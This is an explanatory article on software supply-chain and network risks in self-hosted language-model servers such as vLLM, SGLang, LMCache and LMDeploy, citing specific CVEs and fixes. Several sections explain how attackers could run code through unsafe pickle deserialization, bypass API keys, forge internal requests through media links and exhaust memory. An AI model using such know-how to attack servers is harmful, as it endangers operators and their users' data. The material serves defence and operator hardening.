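# Software supply-chain risks in self-hosted language-model servers: vLLM, container images and open-weight models without safety filters

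## What does an organisation run when it serves a language model itself?

Most people use a large language model through a hosted service, where a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic runs the model on its own machines and returns answers over the internet. An organisation can also run a model on machines it controls, which makes it the model's operator. It picks an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters (the weights) anyone can download and run, and loads it with a serving engine, a program that puts the model onto graphics processors (GPUs) and answers requests. Operators usually want to keep confidential text in house, control costs, or stay on one version of a model for as long as they like.

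The operator writes very little of what it runs. Outside developers wrote the serving engine and the hundreds of packages it depends on, and another company trained the model. The server's safety depends largely on their work and on how the software and model reached the operator.

vLLM is the most widely used open-source serving engine. It processes many users' requests together and manages the memory this requires. A GPU that writes text for one user spends most of its time fetching weights from memory rather than calculating. As Gordic explains in *Inside vLLM*, computing the next word for ten users can take about as long as computing it for one, so grouping requests lets the same hardware produce far more text. vLLM also accepts requests in the same format as OpenAI's hosted service, so programs written for that service need few changes.

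*Keeping vLLM Production Quality* (Luu, 2026) reports that in July 2026 vLLM had more than 5.6 million monthly installations through pip, Python's package installer, and more than 2.5 million monthly downloads of its container image. Automated build systems download the same files repeatedly, so these figures aren't counts of operators. *Project Update* (Smith, 2026), a maintainer's talk, reports that over 500,000 GPUs run vLLM around the clock, which is a more direct measure of its use. Demand for open-weight models has also grown quickly. *vLLM vs. SGLang* (Clyburn, 2026) reports that these models processed almost 80% of production tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) on the web company Vercel's AI gateway in September 2026, up from less than 10% the previous December. Much of that traffic goes to companies that host open-weight models for others, so it is weaker evidence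 about self-hosting.

### The path of a request

Suppose an employee types a question into an internal chat tool. The tool, called the client, sends a message over HTTP, the protocol of the web. The message contains the model's name, the question, a limit on the length of the answer and a few settings, such as how much randomness to allow in the choice of words.

The message should first reach a gateway, or reverse proxy, a separate program that the operator puts in front of vLLM. The gateway checks who is asking, limits how often they may ask, keeps a log and passes on only the kinds of request that users need. vLLM has its own API key, a password that clients send with their requests, but it protects only some of the server's addresses. Without the key, anyone who can reach the server directly can still get answers through /invocations or stop everyone's work through /pause. vLLM's *Security*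 therefore advises operators not to rely on the key alone.

vLLM's *Architecture Overview* describes how vLLM divides the work behind the gateway among several processes. The API server receives the message. It uses the model's chat template to turn the conversation into one text, and the tokenizer to split that text into tokens, each with its own number. If the request contains a link to a picture or a recording, the API server also fetches that file. It then passes everything to the engine core.

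The engine core runs the scheduler. New requests join a waiting queue, and at every step the scheduler selects which requests the GPUs will process, giving priority to those already producing text. One worker process per GPU holds the weights and does the calculation. In its first pass over a request, the model processes the whole prompt and produces a probability for every possible next token, and vLLM picks one. Each later pass normally adds one more token, until the model produces an end marker or the answer reaches its length limit. vLLM turns the tokens back into text and sends it through the API server and the gateway to the employee's screen, usually piece by piece.

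An ordinary server with four GPUs runs six such processes: one API server, one engine core and four workers. A server with eight GPUs holding four copies of a smaller model runs 17. All of these processes exchange messages with one another without the employee seeing any of it.

### The KV cache and the need for several machines

To choose the next token, a model needs two sets of numbers per layer, the key and the value, for every earlier token. These don't change once the model has computed them, so the engine keeps them in GPU memory, in the KV cache. Without the cache, the model would have to process the entire conversation again for every new token.

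The price is memory. vLLM hands it out in blocks of 16 tokens, and Gordic gives the size of a block in one layer:

bytes per block = 2 × 16 × (number of key-value heads) × (size of a head) × (bytes per number)

The 2 stands for key and value. In a fairly small model with 32 layers, 8 heads of size 128 and two bytes per number, a block needs 65,536 bytes per layer and about 2.1 megabytes in all, or about 131 kilobytes per token. A document of 100,000 tokens would fill 13 gigabytes. A server log in vLLM's *Parallelism and Scaling* shows room for 643,232 tokens, enough for about 15 simultaneous requests of 40,960 tokens each.

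Because this memory is scarce, vLLM shares it between requests. When two requests begin with the same text, such as a company's standing instructions to its chatbot, the second by default reuses the blocks that the first filled. This saves a lot of computation, but it also means that different people's requests use the same memory, and keeping them separate depends on vLLM tracking the blocks correctly.

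The weights take up even more space. A model with 405 billion parameters at two bytes each needs about 810 gigabytes, while an Nvidia H100, a common data-centre GPU, has 80. In the project's example, the operator spreads the model over 16 GPUs, so that each holds about 50 gigabytes of weights and has the rest free for the cache and other working data. With eight GPUs per machine, this takes two machines, which must exchange intermediate results for every token they produce. vLLM doesn't encrypt this traffic, and has sent some of it as pickle, Python's built-in format for storing objects, which can run code when a program reads it back. An operator who moves to a model this large therefore also has to secure the network between the machines.

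### What came from outside

The usual way to install vLLM is as a container image, a packaged file system that holds a program and everything it needs to run. One command, given in vLLM's *Using Docker*, downloads the official image from Docker Hub, a public store of images, and starts it; vLLM then fetches the chosen model from Hugging Face, the main public hub for models. The machine itself needs little more than a GPU driver, Docker and a toolkit that connects the two, as an answer on the project's forum, *Which software components vLLM inference needs*, explains. By the time the first request arrives, the operator has taken in all of the following:

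| Component | What it does | Where it usually comes from |
|---|---|---|
| GPU driver and container software | Let programs in a container use the GPU | Nvidia, Docker |
| Container image | Delivers the software below as one package | Docker Hub |
| Operating-system packages | Supply basic tools and system libraries | A Linux distribution |
| GPU libraries, such as CUDA | Run calculations on the GPU | Nvidia |
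| Python packages | Include vLLM itself and PyTorch, the library that runs the model | PyPI, Python's public package index |
| Weights | Hold what the model learned in training | Hugging Face |
| Tokenizer and configuration | Turn text into tokens; describe the model's structure | The model's page on Hugging Face |
| Chat template | Arranges a conversation as the model expects it | The same page |
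| Model code, for some models | Implements designs that vLLM doesn't know | The same page |

The software rows cover many more packages than they name. Chainguard, a company that sells security-hardened images, builds its own version of the vLLM image, and the inventory at Chainguard's *vllm-openai* lists 617 packages. One handles the AV1 video format, and another is Anthropic's library for calling its hosted models. An operator who wants to serve a text model would be unlikely to ask for either. Most such packages are installed as dependencies, meaning software that other software needs to work, and dependencies can have their own dependencies.

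Even vLLM's developers have at times lost track of its dependencies. Luu describes a test that passed on a Monday and crashed that Wednesday, although nothing in vLLM's code could explain the failure. Hours later, the team found that the build had automatically picked up a new version of FlashInfer, a library of GPU routines. The project has since pinned the exact version of every package in its tests.

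The files that come with a model differ in how much they can do. Weights in the safetensors format, which vLLM looks for first, contain only numbers and descriptions of them. If a model isn't available in that format, vLLM falls back on PyTorch's older one, according to vLLM's guide to its Hugging Face integration. Model code is ordinary Python and can do whatever the server process can do. The operator has to allow it explicitly with the trust_remote_code setting, which vLLM's *Supported Models* mentions as the way to run custom models.

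### Flawed components and malicious ones

A software supply chain consists of a component's authors, the packages they build on, the computers that assemble the finished files, and the sites that distribute them. vLLM's chain is long and changes quickly. One 2026 version contained 584 changes from 270 people, 76 of them first-time contributors, according to vLLM's *Release v0.28.0*. This much activity is a sign of a healthy project, but with a new version about every two weeks, almost no operator can fully review each one.

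Two different things can go wrong in such a chain. The first is that an honest author makes a mistake, which someone may later exploit. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing*, looked for such mistakes in vLLM and in SGLang, another popular serving engine. Their tool sent each engine streams of overlapping requests for eight hours, varying the timing. It found 15 potential vulnerabilities, of which the developers confirmed 10. One of them broke the separation inside the KV cache, so a user's answer contained a value from somebody else's request, even though every request was valid.

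In the second case, an attacker makes the component or alters it before it reaches the operator. The attacker might steal a maintainer's password and publish a malicious version of a package, or upload a model under a name similar to a well-known model's.

Flaws and malicious components call for different defences, which can even conflict. A firewall in front of the server helps against a flaw, because the flaw does no harm until someone reaches it. A malicious component is already inside when it starts to act, so a firewall that blocks incoming connections won't stop it from sending data out. An operator who installs every release within the hour is well protected against known flaws but rather exposed to malicious releases, because an update can deliver harmful code as well as fixes. The two risks can overlap, since an attacker may disguise a back door as a mistake, or use an accidental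 flaw in a build system to tamper with what it produces.

CVE, short for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, is a public catalogue that gives known flaws identifiers made of a year and a number, so that a developer's warning, a scanning tool and an operator's records all refer to the same flaw in the same way. The catalogue is incomplete. Developers confirmed 10 flaws that Zhao and colleagues reported, but only two had an identifier when the paper appeared, with further requests pending. Malicious packages often never get an identifier, because the package index deletes them and the warning circulates by other routes.

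Many entries also carry a CVSS score, a severity rating from 0 to 10. Scores from 7.0 count as high and from 9.0 as critical. Version 3.1, still widely used alongside the newer 4.0, adds a number for the damage to a number for the ease of attack. A flaw that lets anyone on the network run commands of their choice on the machine (remote code execution), with no account and no help from a user, scores 9.8, with 5.9 for full loss of secrecy, integrity and availability and 3.9 for easy access. If the same attack can only crash the server, the damage number falls to 3.6 and the score to 7.5. If the attacker also needs an ordinary account, the score is 6.5. Flaws whose effects spread beyond the vulnerable component can reach 10. The published score normally leaves out the operator's own circumstances, so a flaw rated 9.8 on a port that nobody outside can reach may be less urgent than one rated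 6.5 on a public chatbot.

### What a hosted service does for its customers

A customer of a hosted service also has a software supply chain, but the customer's part of it may be just one small library that sends requests. The provider runs the rest, and its engineers test and install fixes for flaws, often before customers have heard of them. The provider can also monitor all its users for abuse and add safety filters, which are software outside the model that screens requests or answers. Downloaded weights come without this monitoring or filtering. At most, the model has been trained to refuse harmful requests.

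Using a hosted service doesn't necessarily avoid vLLM's flaws, because large online services run it too. *vLLM 2024 Retrospective and 2025 Vision* (vLLM, 2025) names Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus and LinkedIn's AI features. A bug that mixes up two users' requests is arguably worse on a server that strangers share than on one that only colleagues use. But an organisation that runs its own server must itself notice warnings about flaws, judge whether they apply and decide how fast to update. The newest version isn't always the safest choice. In May 2026, vLLM's developers had to follow version 0.20.0 with two emergency patches within days, because it broke one model on some hardware and slowed another.

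The operator is responsible for three parts, each with its own kinds of failure: the server, the container image and the model. The server is vLLM and its processes, and the main concern is that someone could attack it by sending it data. The image holds several hundred packages that the operator did not choose individually. The model is a set of files that may be able to run code when the server loads them, and its weights determine which requests the system refuses.

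## How can someone who reaches the server's internal ports take it over?

At every step, vLLM's scheduler tells the workers which requests to process and which blocks of the KV cache belong to each request. The scheduler and workers are separate processes that normally can't read each other's memory, and in a large deployment they run on different machines, so many of these messages travel through network ports, the numbered addresses at which a program accepts connections. Users have no reason to connect to these internal ports, but in several popular engines, anyone who could reach one could take over the server with a single message.

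Who can reach a port depends partly on which network addresses the program listens on. A program that listens on localhost (127.0.0.1) accepts connections only from its own machine. If it listens on all network interfaces, often written 0.0.0.0, it accepts connections from every network the machine is connected to, which may include the public internet. Developers find this convenient because machines can then connect to each other with little configuration.

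### Why reading a pickle can run code

Inside the scheduler, an instruction to the workers is a Python object, a bundle of named values that may contain other objects. A network carries only bytes, so the sender has to turn the object into bytes (serialization) and the receiver has to rebuild it (deserialization). With JSON, the usual text format for data on the web, a developer has to decide how to represent each kind of object as text, numbers and lists. Pickle handles most Python objects in one line of code, without those decisions. The Python version of ZeroMQ, a messaging library that many engines use, makes this even easier with a function, recv_pyobj, that receives a message and unpickles it in one step.

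Pickle is this flexible because it stores instructions for rebuilding an object along with the object's data. Orca Security, a cloud security company, explains that these instructions name a function to call and the values to pass to it. In a legitimate message, the function creates the expected object. But Python calls whatever function the message names, including functions that run operating-system commands. An attacker's commands then run with the same rights as the serving engine, which can usually read the weights, users' prompts and any access keys stored on the server.

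Checking a message after unpickling it is too late, because any command in the message has already run. VulnCheck's *LMDeploy Remote Code Execution via Unsafe Pickle Deserialization* reports that LMDeploy, another serving engine, checked that each message was of the expected type only after pickle had rebuilt it.

Filtering out dangerous functions is also unreliable. SGLang's restricted pickle reader blocks functions on a list, but CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, reported in July 2026 that the list was incomplete and a researcher had got past it. Such a list fails if developers miss even one function that an attacker could use to run a command. Formats that contain only data, such as JSON or the more compact binary format msgpack, are safer because a message can't simply name a function to run. The receiving program can still have bugs in how it handles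 the data.

### ShadowMQ: one mistake in many engines

In 2024, Oligo Security found this problem in Llama Stack, Meta's toolkit for building applications on its language models. Llama Stack used recv_pyobj on a ZeroMQ socket (a program's end of a network connection) that accepted connections without checking who made them. Meta switched to JSON in October 2024, and the flaw was assigned the identifier CVE-2024-50050. The developers of ZeroMQ's Python library also addressed the issue (The Hacker News, 2025).

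Oligo then found nearly identical code in vLLM, SGLang, Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM, Modular's Max Server and Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve. It published the findings in November 2025 under the name ShadowMQ.

The unsafe use of pickle spread partly through copied code. SGLang's vulnerable file begins with a note that it was adapted from vLLM, and Modular borrowed from both. Oligo doesn't show that vLLM copied from Llama Stack in the same way, and some teams probably made the mistake on their own. LightLLM unpickled messages from strangers over WebSockets rather than ZeroMQ, according to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-26220* (2026). Its developers are unlikely to have copied that from code for a ZeroMQ socket, so pickle's convenience may matter as much as copying.

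Where developers did copy code, the usual warnings don't cover every copy. The CVE for vLLM's flaw names vLLM, so a scanner that looks for affected versions of vLLM won't flag the same lines in SGLang, and someone has to find the flaw again in each project.

The projects responded in different ways, as Oligo's account from November 2025 shows:

| Project | CVE | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Stack | CVE-2024-50050 | Replaced pickle with JSON in October 2024 |
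| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | Made a new engine the default in place of the vulnerable one, by May 2025 |
| TensorRT-LLM | CVE-2025-23254 | Added an HMAC check in May 2025 |
| Modular Max Server | CVE-2025-60455 | Replaced pickle with msgpack in June 2025 |
| SGLang | None listed | Made incomplete fixes |
| Sarathi-Serve | None listed | Made no fix |

Replacing pickle with JSON or msgpack removes the cause of the vulnerability. An HMAC leaves pickle in place but restricts who can use it. The sender computes a short code from the message and a secret key. The receiver, which has the same key, recomputes the code and discards the message if the two codes differ. As long as this check happens before unpickling, a message from someone without the key can't run code. An attacker who steals the key, perhaps from another machine in the cluster, can still run code.

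vLLM's flaw affected deployments on several machines that used its older engine, called V0. Vulners' *Remote Code Execution (RCE)* traces it to a subscriber socket, which receives what another machine broadcasts. In vLLM, the primary machine broadcasts to the secondary ones, so an attacker would have had to take over or impersonate the primary in order to attack the rest. The new engine protected operators who moved to it, but presumably not those who kept V0 running.

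Sarathi-Serve, a research project, does not appear to have been fixed since Oligo's report. Until it is, an operator should assume that anyone who can reach its internal ports can control it.

### SGLang's repairs, one socket at a time

SGLang is a more serious case because many companies use it in production. In February 2026, Igor Stepansky of Orca found two more vulnerable sockets. One was in the SGLang feature that generates images and other media. Turning this feature on also started a message broker, a program that passes jobs between processes, on the port just above SGLang's web port. The broker listened on all interfaces and unpickled whatever it received. SGLang had a setting for the broker's address, but the code ignored it. The other socket was in a feature that divides the processing of a request between machines. Both flaws scored 9.8, although an ordinary text-only server had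 neither feature switched on.

CERT/CC drafted a fix that would make the broker listen only on localhost and read messages as msgpack, falling back on pickle for parts of SGLang that hadn't yet switched. Orca noted that the fallback largely defeated the change to msgpack. A malicious pickle isn't valid msgpack, so the broker would fail to read it as msgpack and then load it with pickle. The protection from remote attackers therefore came from the restriction to localhost.

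SGLang's developers didn't respond while Orca and CERT/CC were preparing to publish, and the flaws became public in March without a patch. Version 0.5.10 later fixed them, according to CERT/CC. But Orca had counted more than 20 places where SGLang unpickled data. In May, CERT/CC's *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (2026) described another vulnerable socket, in the media feature, that listened on all interfaces by default. In July, CERT/CC reported another in a backup system for very large models. Neither flaw had a patch when it was disclosed. The July flaw affected versions up to 0.5.14, according to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-14890* (2026), so operators who had installed version 0.5.10 could still be vulnerable if they used the backup system.

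By 30 July, SGLang's developers had begun to replace pickle with msgpack throughout the program. But SGLANG_USE_PICKLE_IPC, the setting that lets its processes exchange pickles, was still on by default, and CERT/CC advised operators to turn it off. SGLang has since reached version 1.0, according to its settings guide, but the default may not have changed and some old sockets may still be unsafe, so operators should check the setting in the version they run.

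### PyNcclPipe: when the address setting didn't work

Some operators use one group of GPUs to process prompts and another to generate answers. The first group must send its KV cache to the second. PyNcclPipe, a component of vLLM's V0 engine, moved the cache directly between GPUs and sent the accompanying control messages as pickles.

vLLM's developers knew that this connection had to stay private. They provided a setting, --kv-ip, in which the operator could enter an address on a private network. To set up the connection, PyNcclPipe used TCPStore, a small PyTorch service that helps cooperating processes find each other and share information. TCPStore used the address when it made connections but ignored it when it chose where to listen. An operator could therefore follow the instructions, enter a private address and still open the port on every network the machine was connected to.

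OSV's *PYSEC-2026-567* (2026), an entry in a public database of flaws, gives the flaw a severity score of 9.8. Three parties found it independently, including a security team at the Chinese technology company Tencent. vLLM's developers reported TCPStore's behaviour to PyTorch's developers, who replied that it was intentional. vLLM 0.8.5 then added a workaround that makes TCPStore listen only on the chosen address. The flaw affected only servers that ran versions 0.6.5 to 0.8.4 and used PyNcclPipe with V0.

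vLLM's links to Mooncake, a separate system for sharing the KV cache between machines, had the same weakness. The sockets read pickles and listened on all interfaces, according to OSV's *CVE-2025-32444* (2025), which also names 0.8.5 as the repaired version.

In the same versions of vLLM, the primary machine's broadcast socket also listened on all interfaces, but this was much less dangerous because the socket didn't unpickle what outsiders sent. Outsiders could connect and receive internal data, though OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2016* (2026) describes that data as useless to an attacker. They could also slow or block the server by opening many connections and never reading from them. This flaw scored 7.5, and version 0.8.5 fixed it as well.

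### LMCache: the same flaw in an add-on

Installing other software alongside vLLM can also add a vulnerable port. *Introducing the Valkey Large Object Module* (Subbarao, McGehee and colleagues, 2026) describes how operators keep KV caches in a machine's ordinary memory, or in a store that all their GPU servers share, when the caches don't fit in GPU memory. The open-source tool LMCache manages this storage.

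In multiprocess mode, LMCache runs as a separate server that vLLM's workers connect to through ZeroMQ. On 7 October 2026, the software company JFrog disclosed that this server didn't authenticate connections and read one type of message with pickle. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) explains that LMCache unpickled the data while still reading the message, before checking the message's type. The flaw, CVE-2026-105192, had a severity score of 9.8 and no fixed version on the day of disclosure.

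By default, the LMCache server listened only on localhost, so other machines couldn't reach it. But operators who want several machines to share a cache have to change that setting. LMCache's own example for Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across many machines, listened on all interfaces, so an operator who copied it would have lost that protection, possibly without noticing. Servers that ran LMCache inside a single vLLM process didn't open the port.

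OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026), an entry in a threat database, dates the advisory for version 0.5.6, which fixes the flaw, to 16 October, nine days after JFrog's disclosure. LMCache now uses msgpack and accepts only a fixed set of data types. The developers also changed the example deployments to listen on localhost and stopped running the containers as root, the account with full control of the system. Because the message format changed, operators probably need to update the cache server and everything that connects to it at the same time.

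The vulnerable code first appeared in version 0.3.9, released in October 2025, a year after Meta fixed the same mistake in Llama Stack. It remained for most of a year after Oligo's report on ShadowMQ. Publicity about a flaw in some projects evidently doesn't ensure that others check their own code for it.

### What an isolated network can and can't prevent

vLLM's developers don't claim that traffic between machines is secure. Their guide calls it insecure by default and tells operators to put the machines on an isolated network, which untrusted machines can't reach. PyTorch's developers take the same position on the tools that vLLM uses to coordinate GPUs. Those tools accept connections from anywhere and leave out authorization for the sake of speed. vLLM also uses them on a single machine, so an operator with just one server needs a firewall too. The guide recommends blocking every incoming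 connection except those to the API server's port, and allowing trusted machines to reach the internal ports where necessary.

The case for relying on network isolation is fairly strong. GPUs exchange large amounts of data for every token, and encrypting or checking all of it could slow them down. Isolation also protects against undiscovered flaws, including ones unrelated to pickle. llama.cpp, a serving engine popular on laptops and small servers, has an optional server that spreads a model over several machines. In November 2026, ThreatRoundup's *CVE-2026-137567* (2026) described a flaw that let anyone who could reach this server write to parts of its memory that should have been off limits, and so crash it or run code. The code that copies data lacked a check. A firewall would have stopped outsiders from reaching the port, whereas switching from pickle to msgpack would not have fixed the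 flaw.

Speed is a weaker reason to use pickle for control messages, because they are small. In vLLM's V0 engine, the bulk data travelled separately through PyTorch, and ZeroMQ carried only descriptions of it. Modular and LMCache both replaced pickle with msgpack. Isolation is good advice for operators, but it gives developers little reason to keep a format that can run code.

Isolation can also fail if it depends on the engine's own settings. With PyNcclPipe and SGLang's broker, an operator could choose a private address and still have a port open to everyone. A firewall outside the engine would have blocked outside connections in both cases. vLLM's broadcast socket used a random port, so a firewall that blocks only known ports could have missed it. It is safer to block all connections by default and allow only those the machines need. Operators can test the firewall by trying to connect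 from a machine that should have no access. Many evidently haven't, since Oligo found thousands of ZeroMQ sockets open to the internet, some clearly belonging to production servers.

Attackers already inside the network are harder to stop. JFrog warned that a firewall reduces the risk from LMCache's flaw but doesn't remove it, because every machine allowed to connect can run code on the cache server. An attacker who takes over one of these machines through a stolen password or a malicious package can use it to attack the others. The risk is greater on a shared cluster, because Kubernetes by default lets every container connect to every other. An operator can restrict access to the vLLM workers, but a compromised worker could still attack the cache, even with an HMAC, because the worker holds the key. Replacing pickle would at least close this route to other machines.

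Attackers didn't need to reach an internal port to exploit LMDeploy. It can also divide prompts and answers between machines, and it has a web address where one machine sends another the address to connect to. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-76850* (2026) explains that LMDeploy took the other machine's address straight from the web request. An attacker could enter the address of a computer they controlled, and LMDeploy would connect to it and unpickle what it sent back. HOL's *CVE-2026-76850* notes that the web address required no login. Version 0.16.0 fixed the flaw.

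LMDeploy itself opened the connection to the attacker, so a firewall that blocks incoming traffic to the internal ports, as vLLM's guide recommends, would not have prevented this attack. A gateway that passes on only the requests users need would have rejected the attacker's instruction. A firewall that also limits outgoing connections to known machines would have kept LMDeploy from reaching the attacker's computer.

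## What can an ordinary API request do to the server?

Even when a firewall blocks the internal ports, the API server's port must stay open to receive requests. Everyone who uses the model can send data there, and so can an attacker who steals a user's password or takes over a program that sends requests to the model. On a public chatbot, strangers choose much of what the server processes. Attackers needed only the ability to send API requests to exploit several flaws in vLLM.

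### Which paths the API key protects

By default, vLLM answers requests from anyone who can reach the server. If the operator sets an API key, vLLM requires the key only for requests whose path, the part of the web address after the server's name, begins with one of a few prefixes. In version 0.33.0, these are /v1, /v2, /inference and /cohere.

*Self-Hosted LLM for Sensitive Data* (Chaudary, 2026) describes a test of that version on 9 November. Chaudary, an engineer who had managed security for a self-hosted system in medical research, put vLLM's key-checking code in front of a small stand-in program. Two paths led to the same function: /v1/chat/completions, where clients normally send conversations, and /invocations, which vLLM offers for compatibility with Amazon's model-hosting service SageMaker. Without a key, a request to the chat path failed, but the same request to /invocations succeeded.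 The test machine had no GPU, so Chaudary didn't run a complete server. A complete server should behave the same way, though, because vLLM also connects both paths to the same functions and its security guide lists /invocations among the paths that need no key.

| Paths open without a key | What a caller can do there |
|---|---|
| /invocations, /generative_scoring, /pooling, /classify, /score, /rerank | Use the model |
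| /pause, /abort_requests | Stop other people's requests |
| /update_weights | Change the model's weights, a function meant for training |
| /metrics, /version, /load | See which model and version is running and how busy the server is |

The list of paths open without an API key changes between versions. The current edition of vLLM's guide lists /inference/v1/generate as protected, but an older edition listed it as open. An operator who blocks dangerous paths one by one would have to check the list at every update, so it is easier to have the gateway allow a few named paths and reject the rest. When Chaudary set up nginx, a widely used reverse proxy, in this way, requests without a key to /invocations and /metrics got a "not found" error.

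Operators can also expose the server through two settings that are off by default. VLLM_SERVER_DEV_MODE, meant for developers, turns on /collective_rpc, which lets a caller run the engine's internal functions. The option --grpc-port opens a second port that has no login or encryption, for programs that call each other using the gRPC protocol. A gateway in front of the normal port does not protect the gRPC port.

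Before version 0.22.0, attackers could bypass the key even on protected paths. Every web request has a Host header, which names the site the client wants. Starlette, the web library that vLLM uses, combined this header with the path to rebuild the full address, and vLLM's key check took the path from the rebuilt address. Because Starlette didn't reject characters such as "/" in the Host header, a client could send a header that gave the key check an unprotected path while the server delivered the request to a protected one.

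The security company X41 D-Sec found the flaw in a source-code audit, according to Corgea's *vLLM*, which reproduces the project's advisory. NixOS's *vLLM* says the flaw, CVE-2026-48746, dates back to version 0.3.0 and has a severity score of 9.1. Servers behind nginx were safe, presumably because nginx rejects malformed Host headers.

### How a video link could hand over the server

Some models can answer questions about a video. When a request links to a video, the API server decodes it into separate images before passing them to the model. In February 2026, vLLM's developers disclosed that a malicious video could let an attacker run commands on the server. The flaw, CVE-2026-22778, combined a leaked memory address with a bug in a video decoder.

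The address mattered because operating systems place parts of a program at random addresses each time it starts, a common defence called address space layout randomisation. An attacker who can overwrite a program's memory usually wants to redirect the program to a useful piece of existing code, which requires knowing where that code is. A wrong guess normally just crashes the program.

vLLM gave most of the answer away in an error message. When a client sent a broken image, PIL, a Python library for handling images, reported that it couldn't identify the file. Python's standard description of an object includes the object's place in memory, and PIL's message contained such a description. vLLM returned the message to the client unchanged. NVD, the US government's database of known flaws, puts the effect at a drop from 4 billion possible guesses to about 8. In powers of two, that is from 2³²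 to 2³, so one error message revealed about 29 of 32 random bits.

The decoder bug was in FFmpeg, a widely used collection of video software. vLLM decodes videos with the library OpenCV, which contains its own copy of FFmpeg. OX Security's *Millions of AI Servers at Risk* explains that the bug affected JPEG2000, an image format that videos can use for their frames. The decoder stores brightness and colour separately and reserves less memory for colour, which usually has a lower resolution. The file labels which data is brightness and which is colour, and the decoder followed these labels without checking that the data would fit. A mislabelled file could therefore make it write brightness data into the smaller space for colour. The excess overwrote whatever was next to that space in memory, and with the leaked address, an attacker could use this to make the server run a command.

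Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* traces the decoder bug to an FFmpeg flaw tracked separately as CVE-2025-9951. An operator who saw a warning about FFmpeg might not have connected it with vLLM, because FFmpeg came bundled inside OpenCV and might not have appeared in a list of installed packages.

The flaw, which scored 9.8, affected versions from 0.8.3 until 0.14.1, but only if the server ran a model that accepts video. GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) notes that requiring an API key didn't prevent the attack, since the attacker could send the video to /invocations. The flaw also reached companies that had never installed vLLM directly, because Red Hat builds it into several products. NVD's record shows that Red Hat listed another version of its AI Inference Server as affected on 29 June, almost five months after the disclosure.

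vLLM 0.14.1 removed memory addresses from error messages and updated OpenCV to a fixed version. For operators who couldn't update, OX Security suggested turning off the video model. Red Hat listed no workaround that met its standards for ease of use and stability, which is reasonable if the operator's users need video.

The fix for the error messages was incomplete. vLLM's developers had added a filter in four places in the code for requests in OpenAI's format. GitLab's *CVE-2026-54236* (2026) reports that other code, including the code for requests in Anthropic's format, still sent the unfiltered message in all versions up to 0.23.0. The leak can't run code by itself, and the newer OpenCV no longer has the known decoder bug. But the leak would make the next memory bug in a decoder much easier to exploit. As with SGLang's sockets, fixing each known place doesn't protect places added later.

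### Sending the server to an internal address

A media link can do harm even if the file behind it is harmless or doesn't exist. The server fetches the link, usually from inside a private network that the user can't access. If the user supplies a link to an internal address, the server sends a request there. Security researchers call this server-side request forgery.

One likely target is the metadata service at 169.254.169.254, where many cloud providers give a machine information about itself, sometimes including temporary access keys. The attacker may never see the reply, because vLLM will probably fail to decode anything that isn't an image, but the request can still have an effect. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2020* gives the example of llm-d, a system that coordinates many vLLM servers, where a forged request could send false reports about the state of the KV cache and so make the cluster unstable.

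vLLM originally fetched media from any address that a user supplied. OSV's *GHSA-3f6c-7fw2-ppm4* (2025) rates this flaw, CVE-2025-6242, at 7.1. The remedy was a new option, --allowed-media-domains, with which the operator lists the sites that vLLM may download from. vLLM applies no restriction unless the operator sets the option.

Attackers could then get around the list in several ways:

- vLLM checked the address with one Python library and downloaded the file with another. GitLab's *CVE-2026-24779* (2026) explains that the two libraries interpreted backslashes differently, so an address could appear to belong to an allowed site and lead somewhere else.
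- Version 0.15.1 repaired this, but one of vLLM's two download functions used yet another library to read addresses. Averlon's *CVE-2026-25960* describes the resulting bypass, which version 0.17.0 closed.
- In August 2026, Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-73560* (2026) reported that the code for one model, MiMo-V2-Omni, downloaded media by itself and never consulted the list. It would also open any file on the server that the vLLM process could read. Version 0.26.0 fixed it.

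A permitted site can also redirect vLLM to a forbidden one. Operators can prevent this by setting VLLM_MEDIA_URL_ALLOW_REDIRECTS to 0, which the guide recommends in addition to the list of permitted sites.

A firewall that limits outgoing connections is a useful second barrier because it checks the address the server actually connects to, regardless of how a library interprets a backslash. But if vLLM has to contact a system such as llm-d, the firewall must allow that connection, and a forged request can use it too. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2011* (2026) points out that such a system can't easily distinguish requests that vLLM makes for its own work from those that a user has provoked.

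### Requests that use up memory

Crashing a server is much easier than taking it over. A common way is to send a small compressed file that expands into a very large picture or a long stretch of silence. Client-supplied embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model uses internally in place of words or images, can expand even more. A client can describe an enormous table by listing only its few non-zero entries, so a message of a few hundred bytes can expand to hundreds of gigabytes.

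vLLM's guide describes limits on all of these:

| What vLLM limits | Default limit |
|---|---|
| File downloaded from a link | 256 megabytes |
| Decoded image | About 179 million pixels, or some 680 megabytes |
| Audio | 25 megabytes as a file, 10 minutes once decoded |
| Embeddings from a client | 2 gigabytes |
| Separate answers to one request | 16,384 |

The last number is high. A client can ask for several answers to the same prompt, and each one adds to the server's work. The guide suggests capping the number of answers at 64 or 128 on a public server.

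A file-size limit protects the server's memory only if the server checks it before loading the file. Up to version 0.17.0, vLLM read linked image and audio files of any size into memory, according to Enginsight's *CVE-2026-37237* (2026). Versions 0.22.0 and 0.23.0 had the 25-megabyte limit for audio, but Debian's *CVE-2026-55646* explains that the server checked an upload's size only after loading the whole file into memory.

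CVE-2026-116177 undid an existing limit on image size. PIL rejects images above a certain number of pixels and stores that number in one process-wide variable. The code for Nemotron-VL, a family of Nvidia models that process images, changed the variable when it started. According to Ferris (2026), in *vLLM Patches Unauth Memory DoS in 0.25.0*, a request handled by this code could then make the server reserve memory without limit until it crashed. The attacker needed no account, and the flaw scored 7.5. It affected vLLM versions 0.10.2 to 0.24.x, though presumably only on servers that ran one of these models.

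Ferris argues that the score understates the harm, because a GPU server takes longer to restart than a web server and may lose work that it can't resume. The article, from 26 October 2026, dates the patch to that week. But version 0.25.0 must have come out by mid-August, when the advisory on MiMo-V2-Omni named 0.26.0 as a fixed version. Operators who waited for a warning about the flaw therefore stayed vulnerable for at least two months longer than those who updated routinely over the summer.

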